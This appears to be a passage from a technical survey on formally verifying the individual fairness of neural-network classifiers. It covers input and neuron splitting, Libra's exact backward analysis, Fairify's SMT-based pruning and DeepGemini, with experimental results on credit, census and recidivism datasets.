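The table shows the lower bounds that different abstract domains give after these cuts. DeepPoly and zonotopes give the same values as triangles here.

| Cuts | Boxes | Symbolic intervals | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.8 | −1.8 | −0.96 |
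| x₂ at 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.86 |
| x₁ at 4 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −0.75 |
| x₁ at 4 and 6 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

The best attribute to cut therefore depends on the abstract domain. Boxes lose precision because they do not capture that x₂ moves the two neurons in opposite directions. Narrowing x₂, unlike narrowing x₁, reduces that loss.

A common rule multiplies each attribute's range by the largest gradient the output can have with respect to it, and cuts the attribute with the largest product. ReluVal, the symbolic-interval verifier from the previous section, uses this rule. In the example, the output changes by at most 0.2 per unit of x₁, when both neurons are on, and by at most 0.6 per unit of x₂, when only one is. The products are 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the rule picks x₁. That is the better choice for triangles, but with ReluVal's own symbolic intervals the first cut does not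 tighten the bounds. The product estimates how much an attribute can change the output, not how much a cut will tighten the bounds. A poor choice slows verification but does not affect soundness.

### Cuts along hyperplanes

Bisection can also fail to prove a true bound, no matter how many times it is repeated. Hjort and Rezine's example is the network for the larger of two inputs from the previous section, written here as x + max(0, y − x), whose triangle bound was 1.5 instead of 1. Any box with a corner at (1, 1) contains points on both sides of the line x = y, so the neuron is unstable there and the triangle's upper edge is too high. If the box has sides of length w, the upper bound is 1 + w/2. Halving the sides brings this bound closer to 1, but it always stays above 1. Bisection could still prove a weaker limit, such as 1.01.

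Splitting the input space once along the line x = y fixes whether the neuron is on or off in each part. The output is x where the neuron is off and y where it is on.

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, makes such cuts automatically. It picks an unstable neuron whose weighted sum it has already bounded below and above by linear formulas in the inputs. It creates up to three pieces: one where the lower formula is at least zero, so the neuron is on; one where the upper formula is at most zero, so the neuron is off; and one for any remaining inputs. These pieces are not boxes in the original attributes, so DCut changes the coordinates to make the cut parallel to an axis and uses a linear-programming solver to find the new ranges. The linear programs stay small because they involve only the inputs and the cuts made so far.

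The box in the new coordinates covers more than the piece, so the upper bound in the example is still 1.5. But DCut can now treat the neuron as on, and when it repeats the analysis in the original coordinates, the bound is exactly 1.

On the ACAS Xu benchmark, DCut needed fewer pieces than ReluVal in about 94% of cases. In one case it proved the property with 64 pieces, while ReluVal needed 33,000. The cuts may not account for the whole reduction, because DCut also uses tighter linear bounds than ReluVal. DCut was faster in only about 12% of cases, since each cut requires the linear-programming solver. It is also not guaranteed to finish.

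### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

A verifier can also fix a neuron's state directly, assuming the neuron is on in one subproblem and off in the other. Akinwande and colleagues describe both kinds of split as standard steps in branch and bound. In Ma and colleagues' network, fixing one neuron leaves the bound at −0.96, and fixing both gives the exact bound, −0.6.

Neuron splits require a change to the bound analysis, whereas input splits only require running it again on narrower ranges. Assuming that a neuron is on restricts which inputs are possible, but ordinary linear bound propagation treats each neuron independently and cannot use that restriction. β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, uses it by adding the assumptions to the bounds with adjustable multipliers, which it optimises together with the slopes.

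Input splitting and neuron splitting also scale differently. Halving the range of every attribute once produces 2ⁿ boxes for n attributes. Fixing every unstable neuron produces up to 2ᵐ cases for m unstable neurons, and m grows with the size of the network. Neuron splitting suits image classifiers better because they have thousands of inputs, and narrowing the range of one pixel barely changes the bounds.

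Input splitting usually suits tabular fairness problems better than neuron splitting. The datasets have only 13 to 20 attributes, many with only a few possible values. The regions cover large parts of a population, so many neurons are unstable, and comparing two copies of the network doubles their number. Input splitting also produces boxes, which are easier to use because they describe groups of people. A developer can act on the finding that a network is fair to applicants with interview scores of 3 to 5, whereas a list of active neurons does not describe such a group.

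Enumerating activation patterns sometimes produces fewer cases than dividing the inputs. The German Credit network with nine hidden neurons has at most 2⁹ = 512 activation patterns, whereas halving each of the 19 unprotected attributes once would produce 524,288 boxes. Urban and colleagues combine the two methods in Libra, which divides the inputs until few enough neurons are unstable and then examines the remaining patterns.

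### Making the inputs finite

Neuron splitting always ends, because a network has finitely many neurons. Bisection also ends if every attribute takes finitely many values, since the boxes eventually shrink to single individuals. With real-valued attributes, bisection may go on forever, even for a network that ignores the protected attribute. Unless the boundary between the two classes follows the edges of the boxes, some box will always contain individuals of both classes, and separate bounds on each group's outputs cannot determine whether the network is fair within that box.

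One solution is to round the inputs. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a rounding step q in front of a network f, so that the deployed system computes f(q(x)). The network then receives only finitely many different inputs, and the verifier can run it on all of them. For ACAS Xu-type networks, rounding the five inputs to 32, 41, 41, 4 and 4 values gives 860,672 combinations. Jia and Rinard ran their larger network on every combination in 0.87 seconds on a single processor core. The resulting outputs are enough to check any number of properties of single inputs. ReluVal took 171 seconds to check one property of the unrounded network.

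The answer is exact. The check can run the same code as the deployed system, so it avoids the rounding errors of a verifier that models computer arithmetic imprecisely. But the answer applies only to the network with the rounding step included, so the operator has to deploy that version and accept any loss of accuracy.

A network that first rounds its inputs to a grid never processes values between the grid points, so checking every grid point cannot miss a violation. The original network does process those values, and Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023) warn in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* that testing on regularly spaced samples can miss violations when they are rare.

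In fairness checking, rounding reduces accuracy little when attributes are already whole numbers, such as age in years. It also never separates two people who differ only in a protected attribute, because their other attributes round to the same values. But with many attributes, even a finite input space can be too large to run the network on every input, as with the German Credit network in the first section, so a verifier usually still needs boxes to cover the space.

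### Keeping pairs in the same region

When input splitting is used to prove fairness, the pieces must cover every pair of people being compared, not just every input. A robustness proof can check each input separately, so any set of pieces that covers the region is enough. In a fairness proof, if a cut separates the two members of a pair, checking each piece separately never compares them.

If a hiring network passes every woman and rejects every man, a verifier that splits the input domain by gender gets one region where everyone passes and one where everyone fails. Each region looks fair when checked alone, although the network discriminates against every man.

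Urban and colleagues call a division of the inputs fair if every region allows every value of the protected attributes. By their lemma, a network is then individually fair on the whole domain exactly when it is individually fair on each region, so a verifier can check the regions independently and in parallel.

The definition, taken literally, is slightly too weak for regions of arbitrary shape. One region could contain a woman with a score of 1 and a man with a score of 2, and another region a man with a score of 1 and a woman with a score of 2. Both regions contain both genders, but neither contains two people with the same score. Libra avoids this because its regions are boxes and it only cuts along unprotected attributes, so a box that contains a person also contains everyone who differs from them only in protected attributes.

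The condition does not prevent a verifier from computing separate bounds for women and men, as long as it compares the results for the same box. The hiring network from the first section shows how this works. Over the whole domain, the bounds settled neither group's decision. Cutting only along interview score and experience, with triangle bounds for each gender, five boxes are enough to settle all 30 pairs:

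| Score | Years of experience | Women | Men | Pairs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 0 to 5 | pass | pass | 18 | certified |
| 2 | 0 to 3 | pass | pass | 4 | certified |
| 2 | 4 to 5 | pass | fail | 2 | falsified |
| 1 | 0 to 3 | pass | fail | 4 | falsified |
| 1 | 4 to 5 | fail | fail | 2 | certified |

The six violations are the ones found earlier by running every pair, and the first cut alone certifies 18 of the 30 pairs.

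Under ε-fairness, the condition also restricts cuts along unprotected attributes. If ages may differ by up to five years, the network must treat a woman of 40 and a man of 41 alike, and a cut between 40 and 41 would separate them. Biswas and Rajan's algorithm keeps such pairs together by never dividing an attribute that has a tolerance. This makes the bounds looser, because the attribute keeps its full range in every region. Another option would be to extend the upper end of each region by the tolerance, so that neighbouring regions overlap and every pair lies inside at least one of them.

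As printed, the algorithm makes no such exception for protected attributes. If age were the protected attribute and the maximum range were ten years, it would divide people by age and never compare a 25-year-old with a 60-year-old. This doesn't affect Biswas and Rajan's main results, because they used a maximum range of 100 where age was protected, and race and sex have too few values for the algorithm to divide them.

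## Libra: a cheap forward pass and an exact backward pass

Libra divides the inputs into regions, then runs an exact analysis on those where bounds alone are inconclusive. Urban and colleagues start from a simpler method that gives correct answers but is far too slow, and reduce the number of cases it has to examine.

### Working back from the decision

The simpler method takes each output class in turn and works out which inputs lead to it. It then drops the protected attribute from each set of inputs, keeping only the combinations of unprotected attributes. Write X_c for the inputs that receive class c, and π(X_c) for what remains of that set after the protected attribute is gone. The network is individually fair exactly when

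π(X_c) ∩ π(X_d) = ∅ for all classes c ≠ d.

If two of these sets overlap, some combination of unprotected attributes can lead to either class, depending on the protected attribute.

Suppose a lender's network refuses credit to people over 60 who ask for more than 10,000 and approves everyone else. If we ignore age, the refusals cover all amounts above 10,000, and the approvals cover every amount because younger people are always approved. The two sets overlap above 10,000, so the network discriminates by age for those amounts.

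To find the inputs for a class, the analysis starts with the condition that this class has the highest output, which is a set of linear inequalities and therefore a polyhedron. Going back through a layer's weighted sums only substitutes one linear formula for another, so the polyhedron stays exact. Going back through a ReLU can split the polyhedron in two, because the on and off states put different conditions on the previous layer. A network with n hidden neurons can therefore require 2ⁿ cases for each class, about a million for 20 neurons and a trillion for 40. Enclosing each pair of polyhedra in a single larger one would limit the number of cases, but the larger one would include inputs that don't lead to the class, and these can cause false alarms.

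### The forward pass

Many of the 2ⁿ activation patterns never occur. Within a small region, most neurons may be stable, and the backward analysis then has to consider both states only for the rest. Urban and colleagues describe a region by an abstract activation pattern, which records the state of every neuron known to be stable and leaves the others open. An abstract pattern with k open neurons represents 2ᵏ ordinary patterns.

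Libra finds these patterns with a forward pass that uses a cheap abstract domain such as boxes. The user sets two limits. U is the largest number of unstable neurons allowed in a region, and L is the smallest side a region may have, with every numerical attribute scaled to run from 0 to 1. Starting with the whole domain, Libra computes bounds for a region and does one of four things:

1. If the bounds allow only one class, it certifies the region, since everyone in it gets the same decision.
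2. If at most U neurons are unstable, it saves the region and its pattern for the backward pass.
3. If the region has more unstable neurons but its sides have already shrunk to L, it excludes the region from the analysis.
4. Otherwise, it halves the range of one unprotected attribute and repeats the process on both halves.

Before the backward pass, Libra groups regions with compatible patterns. If one region has neurons 2, 3 and 4 on and another has only neurons 2 and 3 on, an analysis that leaves neuron 4's state open covers both. The backward pass then runs once per class for each group, using lists of polyhedra (disjunctive polyhedra) to keep the cases separate. Finally, Libra restricts the results to each region, drops the protected attribute and looks for overlaps. The groups are independent, so different processors can work on them at the same time.

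### The credit example

Urban and colleagues illustrate the method with a small credit network. Its inputs are the requested amount c and the applicant's age a, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and age is the protected attribute. It has two hidden layers of two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, −0.31c + 0.99a − 0.63)

h₂ = max(0, −1.25c − 0.64a + 1.88)

h₃ = max(0, 0.40h₁ + 1.21h₂)

h₄ = max(0, 0.64h₁ + 0.69h₂ − 0.39)

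The score for refusal is 0.26h₃ + 0.33h₄ + 0.45, and the score for approval is 1.42h₃ + 0.40h₄ − 0.45. The network approves the request when the approval score is higher, which means 1.16h₃ + 0.07h₄ > 0.90.

The constant 1.88 in h₂ comes from the code in the slides by Urban and colleagues. The diagram in the published paper has 1.68 instead, which would not reproduce the paper's result.

The forward pass uses boxes, with U = 2 and L = 0.25. The third neuron is never unstable, because it adds up non-negative values with positive weights.

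| Credit amount | Unstable neurons | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | h₁, h₂, h₄ | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | h₁ | save for the backward pass |
| 0.5 to 1 | h₁, h₂, h₄ | split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | h₁, h₄ | save for the backward pass |
| 0.75 to 1 | h₁, h₂, h₄ | exclude |

The two saved regions cover 75% of the input space. Libra groups them under the pattern "h₂ and h₃ on", which leaves four cases for the backward pass instead of 16.

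In the case where h₁ and h₄ are also on, substituting the formulas into the approval condition gives

1.973c + 0.426a < 1.482.

The oldest applicants, with a = 1, are therefore approved only when c < 0.535, while the youngest are approved for every amount up to 0.75. Once age is removed, the approvals cover the whole second region and the refusals cover amounts from 0.535 to 0.75, so the two overlap across that range. The first region has no refusals, so Libra certifies it.

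Urban and colleagues give the biased range as 0.54 to 0.75, or 21% of the input space. This share includes young applicants who get the credit as well as older ones who don't, because both would get a different decision at some other age. The 21% figure is calculated as if all amounts were equally common. If large requests are rare in practice, a smaller share of applicants will be affected, and Libra can account for this with a different probability distribution.

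The run gives no result for amounts between 0.75 and 1. The bias it found already shows that the whole network is unfair, since one violation is enough, but the 21% figure covers only the part that Libra analysed. If that part had been entirely fair, the run would not have established whether the whole network was fair.

Mazzucato and Urban (2021) later analysed the excluded quarter in *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, by raising U to 3, which was enough to admit it to the backward pass. Nearly all of it was biased, bringing the biased total to 45.76% of the input space, more than twice the original figure. The bias stops only at about 0.993, above which the network rejects even the youngest applicants.

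Lowering L would not have been enough. For amounts above 0.992, age alone can switch h₁, h₂ and h₄ on or off. Age is the protected attribute, and Libra never narrows its range, so all three neurons stay unstable however thin the region becomes. With U = 2 and L = 0, the forward pass with boxes would never stop splitting.

### Soundness and exactness

Libra is sound because neither pass leaves out an input. The forward pass uses over-approximations, so any neuron it finds stable is stable throughout the region. The backward pass then computes, for each class, a set containing every input that the network assigns to that class. If these sets don't overlap after the protected attribute is removed, the exact sets they contain can't overlap either.

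The result is also exact on the regions that Libra analyses, because a ReLU network is linear once the state of every neuron is known. The backward pass considers both states of each unstable neuron and represents each case with its own polyhedron, so it adds no inputs that don't belong, and any overlap is a real violation. Libra reports such an overlap as biased, meaning that for every combination of unprotected attributes in it, at least two values of the protected attribute lead to different classes. If the protected attribute has only two values, this is the same as Kim and colleagues' strict meaning of "falsified".

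Urban and colleagues extend the argument to other piecewise-linear activation functions. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, the method would have to approximate the curve, so it would still be sound but no longer exact.

Both guarantees assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round their results. Urban and colleagues say that covering rounded arithmetic would require abstract domains designed for it. Libra also treats numerical attributes as continuous, so a narrow biased region may fall between the whole-number values that people actually have.

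The percentages that Libra reports are less reliable than its verdicts. Measuring a polyhedron with many dimensions is slow, so Libra encloses each biased region in a box and measures the box instead. Mazzucato and Urban analysed the whole input space of the same network with different domains and numbers of processors, and the estimated biased share ranged from 4.41% to 5.46%.

### Tests with injected bias

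To test whether Libra finds bias where it should, Urban and colleagues altered the training data. They kept only the records of the largest group, such as the largest racial group when race was the protected attribute, and copied each record for every other group with the same outcome, so the protected attribute had no effect on the outcome. They then made a biased version by changing some outcomes and trained eight networks on each version.

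For German Credit, where age was the protected attribute, they randomly gave bad credit ratings to people aged 60 or over who asked for more than €1,000, until 20% of the records had a counterpart that differed only in age and outcome. Each network had 17 inputs and 20 hidden neurons, and Libra analysed its whole input space.

For requests above €1,000, the median biased share was about 6.7% of the input space for networks trained on fair data and 23.4% for those trained on biased data. For smaller requests, the shares were 0.19% and 0.45%, but these requests make up only 4% of the input space. With DeepPoly in the forward pass, the analysis of large requests took a median of five minutes for networks trained on fair data and 16 minutes for those trained on biased data, and the slowest network took almost seven hours.

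Every network trained on the fair data was still biased. The lowest biased share for large requests was 2.2%. Urban and colleagues attribute this to the training process. The training records cover only a small part of the input space, and nothing in them prevents the network from using age elsewhere. Removing bias from the data is therefore not enough to make the network individually fair over its whole domain.

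They also asked narrower questions about networks trained on Compas data, with 19 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and three risk classes. To bias the data, they randomly assigned high risk to African Americans. Among people under 25, the median share of the input space with race bias rose from about 0.3% to 1%. Age bias among men hardly changed, as expected, because the altered outcomes depended only on race.

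Another query treated the number of earlier offences as the protected attribute, to measure its effect on predictions for white defendants. The median biased share of the queried part of the input space was 17.7% for networks trained on fair data and 25.3% for those trained on biased data. Urban and colleagues regard this dependence as natural in a model of reoffending. Libra can check whether a decision depends on any chosen input, but the user has to decide whether that dependence is acceptable. These queries were slow, and one took almost 71 hours with boxes.

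Libra's results move in the right direction when bias is injected into the training data, but this doesn't confirm the individual percentages, because nobody knows how much of that bias each network learned.

### How far it scales

Urban and colleagues measured how network size affects coverage, the share of the input space that Libra can analyse. They used networks with 23 inputs, trained on the Adult Census dataset. The table gives results for U = 10, L = 0.5 and a time limit of 13 hours on a 12-core machine. The forward pass used a version of symbolic intervals in which each unstable neuron's output becomes a new variable.

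| Hidden neurons | Layers | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 layers of 5 | 100% | 56 minutes |
| 12 | 4 layers of 3 | 99.1% | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| 20 | 4 layers of 5 | 89.3% | over 13 hours |
| 40 | 4 layers of 10 | 37.2% | 11 hours 32 minutes |
| 45 | 9 layers of 5 | 49.6% | 3 hours 23 minutes |

For the smallest network, U was as large as the number of hidden neurons, so Libra sent the whole domain straight to the backward pass. The network with 45 neurons was easier than the one with 40 because it has narrower layers. In a deep, narrow network, fixing the state of one neuron tends to fix the states of more neurons in later layers, so fewer patterns cover more of the input space.

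Urban and colleagues argue that the size of the analysed input space matters more than the size of the network. They tested this on networks with up to 1,280 hidden neurons, setting U to a tenth of the number of neurons and L to 0.25. With symbolic intervals, Libra covered 61% of the whole input space for 80 neurons and 24% for 320, and ran out of time for 1,280. When the query was limited to single white people aged up to 53.5 with private-sector, blue-collar jobs, a group that makes up 0.009% of the input space, Libra covered more than 99.9% of the group for every network. The largest network took 25 minutes with symbolic intervals and under eight minutes with boxes.

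These results provide little evidence about the exact backward pass, because practically no regions reached it in the networks with 320 and 1,280 neurons. The forward pass had already certified nearly everything that Libra covered, which it can do only where everyone in a region gets the same class. Libra can analyse some networks with more than a thousand neurons, as Urban and colleagues claim, but in those tests it worked almost entirely as an ordinary bound-based verifier.

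A more precise forward pass takes longer for each region but often saves time overall, because it leaves fewer regions for the much slower backward pass. On a network with 20 hidden neurons trained on a Japanese credit dataset, Urban and colleagues covered the whole input space with U = 4. The loose bounds from boxes left 15,446 regions for the backward pass, and the analysis took more than six hours. With DeepPoly, 425 regions remained and the analysis took 17 minutes.

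### Reduced products

Mazzucato and Urban improved the forward pass by adding Neurify's parallel-line relaxation as another abstract domain and by letting Libra combine domains in a reduced product, which runs several domains side by side and shares information between them. Libra shares the numerical bounds on each neuron. If one domain gives a range of −1 to 4 and another gives 0 to 5, both can soundly continue with 0 to 4 because the true value lies in both ranges. The narrower range reduces the error at the next unstable ReLU, so the combination can be more precise than any of its domains alone.

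This helps because no single domain is always the most precise. DeepPoly and Neurify keep more information about relations between neurons, but they sometimes give a ReLU's output a negative lower bound, while the symbolic domain always sets that bound to at least zero. On the Adult Census network with 20 hidden neurons, the symbolic domain covered 56.1% of the input space and Neurify covered 53.1%, although researchers generally believe Neurify's method is strictly better than its symbolic predecessor.

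The table compares the most precise product, which combines DeepPoly, Neurify and the symbolic domain, with the best domain from the earlier version of Libra. The networks are the same as in the previous table, with U = 5 and L = 0.5.

| Hidden neurons | Best earlier domain | Time | Product | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.7% | 4 min 52 s | 99.4% | 4 min 40 s |
| 12 | 76.7% | 2 min 27 s | 77.3% | 2 min 30 s |
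| 20 | 56.1% | 9 min 7 s | 68.2% | 8 min 9 s |
| 40 | 38.7% | 37 min 16 s | 51.2% | 38 min 27 s |
| 45 | 51.2% | 5 min 14 s | 55.5% | 6 min 22 s |

The largest gain was 12.5 percentage points, for the network with 40 neurons, where the analysis took just over a minute longer. That comparison slightly favors the product because DeepPoly was unusually slow on this network. Neurify alone covered 41.2% in under 11 minutes.

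In a smaller example from Urban and Mazzucato's documentation for *Libra*, the tool uses boxes to certify 23.4% of a three-input network's input space, finds bias in 71.9% and leaves 4.7% unanalysed. Switching to the symbolic domain or DeepPoly removes the unanalysed part and raises the biased share to 73.4%.

Mazzucato and Urban also gave Libra a way to choose U and L automatically. The search starts with strict limits and, whenever a region exceeds them, alternates between raising U by one and halving L. For the Adult Census network with 20 neurons, the search ended at U = 6 and L = 1/64 and covered the whole input space. When they started with those final values instead, the analysis had not finished after six days.

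Grouping regions by pattern reduces the number of backward runs, but the original implementation had to check the regions in a group one after another, so a single large group could keep one processor busy while the others were idle. Mazzucato and Urban also sped up the backward pass by giving up some of that reduction and repeating some runs so that the checks could happen in parallel. In one case, the time for the backward pass fell from about 22 minutes to five.

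With all these changes, full coverage of the network with 20 neurons took 6 hours 43 minutes on four processors and 1 hour 12 minutes on 64. Libra certified about 95% of the input space. The product domain was about 14% faster on average than the symbolic domain, a modest gain compared with its effect on coverage.

### The price of exactness

Later researchers have criticised Libra mainly for being slow. Kim and colleagues point out that it can take several hours to analyse a network with 20 hidden neurons, even on multiple processors. Mazzucato and Urban's own times support this, though the Japanese credit network is the same size and took only 17 minutes. Kim and colleagues attribute the slowness to the forward pass, whereas Urban and colleagues report that the backward pass usually takes most of the time. Which pass takes longer probably depends on the settings, since a higher U moves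 work from the forward pass to the backward pass. Kim and colleagues' experiments don't resolve the disagreement, because they compared their tool with Fairify and α,β-CROWN rather than with Libra. *DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also reports better efficiency and scalability than earlier fairness certifiers.

Biswas and Rajan also object that Libra can't check ε-fairness and doesn't return counterexamples. The first is a limit of the method itself, because the overlap test only compares people whose unprotected attributes match exactly. The second is easier to fix, because any point in an exact overlap corresponds to a violating pair, which a developer can find by running the network on that point with different values of the protected attribute.

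The extra time lets Libra decide every case within the regions it analyses. In the credit example, it finds that age begins to matter at an amount of about 0.535. A verifier that only computes bounds and bisects the amounts could approach this threshold, but would normally be left with one undecided box around it, because decisions are fair on one side of the threshold and unfair on the other. Libra describes both sides exactly, but may have to examine up to 2ᵁ cases for each pattern.

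## Fairify and DeepGemini: dividing the inputs before calling a solver

Libra uses its own backward analysis for the cases that bounds cannot decide. Fairify and DeepGemini send those cases to an existing constraint solver, and they divide the inputs so that each problem is small enough for the solver to finish.

### The two-copy encoding

Both tools ask the solver for two people who prove the network unfair. Biswas and Rajan write the query as four conditions on a pair x and x′, which must all hold at once:

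1. Every attribute of both people lies within its allowed range.
2. Their unprotected attributes are equal, and their protected attributes differ.
3. y and y′ are the outputs of two copies of the network, one run on x and the other on x′.
4. Either y < 0 and y′ > 0, or y > 0 and y′ < 0.

Many of these networks end in a sigmoid, which turns y into a number between 0 and 1. The class depends only on the sign of y, so the query omits the sigmoid, which leaves the ReLUs as the only nonlinear part. To check ε-fairness, a user replaces the equalities in condition 2 with |xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≤ εᵢ. For targeted fairness, the user narrows the ranges in condition 1.

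The strict inequalities in condition 4 exclude outputs of exactly zero. In the hiring network from the first section, the query would therefore miss the violation in which the man's output is exactly zero. When there are several protected attributes, condition 2 as printed also requires all of them to differ, although the definition of fairness needs only one to differ. If race and sex were both protected, the query would miss two people who differ only in race. This doesn't affect the main results, which use one protected attribute at a time.

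A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula that contains arithmetic. For this query, a SAT result includes a pair of inputs that violates fairness, and an UNSAT result proves that the inputs being checked contain no such pair. If the solver runs out of time, those inputs remain undecided. Biswas and Rajan use Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver.

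Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, describe a more compact version of the encoding for their tool PyFair. Write p and p′ for the two people's protected attributes and n for the unprotected attributes they share. If W_P and W_N are the matching parts of the first layer's weights and b its constants, the two copies start by computing

W_P·p + W_N·n + b and W_P·p′ + W_N·n + b.

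The later layers are two separate copies of the original ones. With one protected attribute, an Adult Census network in this form has 14 inputs, compared with 26 when each person has a separate full set of inputs. This reduction requires both people to have identical unprotected attributes, so this form cannot express ε-fairness. Huang and colleagues also require at least one protected attribute to differ, which closes the gap in condition 2.

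### How Fairify shrinks the network

Z3 alone settled only one of the 25 networks, with or without dividing the inputs. Fairify therefore also uses the division to simplify the network. Within a small region, many neurons are always off, and removing them does not change the network's decisions there.

Fairify divides the inputs by the fixed grid described earlier. For each region, it goes through the network layer by layer:

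1. It bounds each neuron's weighted sum by interval arithmetic. If the upper bound is below zero, the neuron is always off and Fairify marks it for removal. If the lower bound is above zero, the neuron is always on and Fairify drops its ReLU.
2. For each remaining neuron, it asks the solver whether the weighted sum can reach zero or more, given the ranges of the neurons in the previous layer. If not, it marks this neuron for removal too.
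3. It removes the marked neurons and gives the solver 100 seconds to answer the fairness query on the smaller network.

In the hiring network, for example, the weighted sum entering h₂ is at most −0.2 × 4 + 0.7 = −0.1 for applicants with a score of 4 or 5 and no experience, so h₂ is always off for these applicants. The output is then 0.2h₁, which is always positive, so the solver can return UNSAT immediately.

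If the region also includes people with one year of experience, h₂ stays off for all the women but can switch on for men. Fairify prunes one network for the whole region, so it has to keep h₂ in both copies. If it computed bounds for women and men separately, it could remove h₂ from the women's copy.

The single-neuron queries are fast because each contains one weighted sum and no ReLUs. Biswas and Rajan say the queries find inactive neurons that interval arithmetic misses. This is hard to explain, because interval arithmetic is already exact for a single weighted sum when each incoming value has its own independent range. Any extra inactive neurons must come from an implementation detail, such as the two steps using different ranges.

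In one Adult Census region, covering people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week, this pruning removed 86% of the neurons. The solver then found a violation in about 21 seconds. The violation is a pair of 89-year-olds who both work 59 hours a week and, according to Biswas and Rajan, differ only in race.

A solver can return a pair that describes people who could not exist. Huang and colleagues warn that the query has to state which values are valid, for example that a category must take exactly one of its values. Adult Census records education twice, as a category and as a number. Fairify's boxes let the two vary independently, so the region above includes people whose two entries contradict each other.

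### Pruning by simulation

If the solver runs out of time, Fairify prunes further without proof. It runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and looks for neurons that never switch on. It removes the ones whose recorded magnitudes are very small compared with those of active neurons in the same layer, then gives the solver another 100 seconds.

Such a neuron may still switch on for some inputs. If it does for one input in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 random inputs will miss it about 37% of the time. An UNSAT answer at this stage is therefore a proof only about the pruned network. A SAT answer is easier to use, because running the original network on the pair shows whether the violation is real.

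Biswas and Rajan reply that the developer can deploy the pruned network, which has the guarantee. They report that this pruning caused no loss of accuracy. However, Fairify prunes each region differently, so the deployed system would have to look up each applicant's region and run the matching pruned copy. The guarantee would still hold in certified regions, because two people who differ only in the protected attribute fall in the same region and get the same copy. But the bank would be running hundreds or thousands of small networks instead of the one it trained.

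Few of the published results depend on this step. Adding up Biswas and Rajan's results for the 25 networks, Fairify processed 3,020 regions, found violations in 1,151, certified 1,735 and left 134 undecided. It tried the heuristic pruning on 182 regions and got a verdict for 48 of them, so at most 48 of the certificates apply only to a pruned network. (The paper's text gives different rates, with 13.98% of cases attempted and 19.38% of those successful, perhaps because it includes runs with other protected attributes.)

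### What Fairify found in 25 networks

After 30 minutes per network, 19 networks had known violations, six were still unknown and none had a complete certificate. The test is more likely to find a violation than to prove fairness, because one violating region is enough to show that a network is unfair, while a proof of fairness needs a certificate for every region.

The table shows seven of the networks. BM, GC and AC stand for Bank Marketing, German Credit and Adult Census, with age, sex and race as the protected attributes. The last column gives the average share of neurons that Fairify removed with proof.

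| Network | Hidden neurons | Regions in the grid | Violation found | Certified | Undecided | Not reached | Neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM6 | 18 | 510 | 156 | 354 | 0 | 0 | 76% |
| BM4 | 300 | 510 | 1 | 30 | 6 | 473 | 91% |
| GC3 | 9 | 201 | 195 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 69% |
| GC4 | 10 | 201 | 2 | 199 | 0 | 0 | 63% |
| AC9 | 12 | 16,000 | 399 | 342 | 0 | 15,259 | 19% |
| AC4 | 200 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 15,992 | 67% |
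| AC11 | 40 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 15,991 | 11% |

Fairify settled every region for only three networks, BM6, GC3 and GC4. GC4 came closest to a full certificate, with violations in two of its 201 regions.

Biswas and Rajan define coverage as the share of regions that end with either verdict. It reached 100% for one Bank Marketing network and 99.6% for another, but was below 0.1% for eight of the 12 Adult Census networks. The main reason for the difference is that they set the maximum range to 100 for Bank Marketing and German Credit but to 10 for Adult Census, which produced 16,000 regions instead of a few hundred. Fairify settled 741 regions of AC9, more than Bank Marketing has in total, but this was only 4.6% of the AC9 regions. At the same average speed, checking every region would take about 11 hours for AC9 and 33 days for AC5, which has 128 hidden neurons. The regions are independent,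 so using more processors would shorten this.

The size of the network also matters. A region that uses up both solver limits takes more than three minutes, so half an hour is enough for only eight or nine of them, as happened with AC4 and AC11. One German Credit network with 100 hidden neurons reached only 2% coverage on a grid of 201 regions.

One advantage of a finer grid is that narrower ranges let Fairify remove more neurons. When Biswas and Rajan retried the six networks with unknown results, using smaller regions and twice the time, the share of neurons removed from AC4 rose from 67% to 92%, and Fairify found violations in 15 of the 24 regions it processed. For AC11, the share rose only from 11% to 21%, and all nine regions it reached stayed undecided. With a fixed grid, the user has to choose between many small regions that are easier to check and fewer large ones that are harder,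 before knowing which parts of the domain are hard.

Biswas and Rajan also ran two narrower, targeted queries on each network, with an hour for each. Fairify found violations in 21 networks for one set of queries and 22 for the other. It left the rest unresolved, so it did not certify any network as fair for a whole targeted group either. Nine of the 12 Adult Census networks were unfair even among people aged 30 to 35.

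Starting from 1,500 records per dataset and changing only the protected attribute, Huang and colleagues found fairness violations in 23 of the 25 networks, including five of the six that Fairify left unknown. They used concolic testing, which runs the network on a real input, records which neurons are on, and uses a solver to find a new input that takes a different path through the network. They found no violations in the sixth unknown network, GC5, a German Credit network with 124 hidden neurons, but Kim and colleagues did, with age as the protected attribute.

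GC4 was the other network on which the concolic search failed. The search found no violations after 14.5 hours and all 1,500 records, while Fairify covered the entire domain in a few minutes and found violations in two regions. The search only tried changing the protected attribute of the people in those records, and violations in GC4 are evidently rare.

Huang and colleagues also tested how hard it is to prove fairness when the answer is obvious. They took the five German Credit networks and set every weight leading from age to zero, so that age could not affect the output. PyFair, which explores the two-copy network path by path without dividing the inputs, certified only the two smallest within the 1,800-second limit, and the one with nine hidden neurons took 1,798 seconds. An exhaustive search has to rule out every path, even when the answer can be read directly from the weights.

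### DeepGemini: dividing only where needed

Xie and colleagues also combine two copies of the network that share their unprotected inputs. They prove that the original network is fair exactly when both copies predict the same class for every input to the combined network. This turns fairness into a safety property, a statement about which outputs one network may produce, so any verifier for such properties can check it. DeepGemini uses Marabou, a solver designed for neural networks, which Athavale and colleagues later used for their confidence-based version of fairness.

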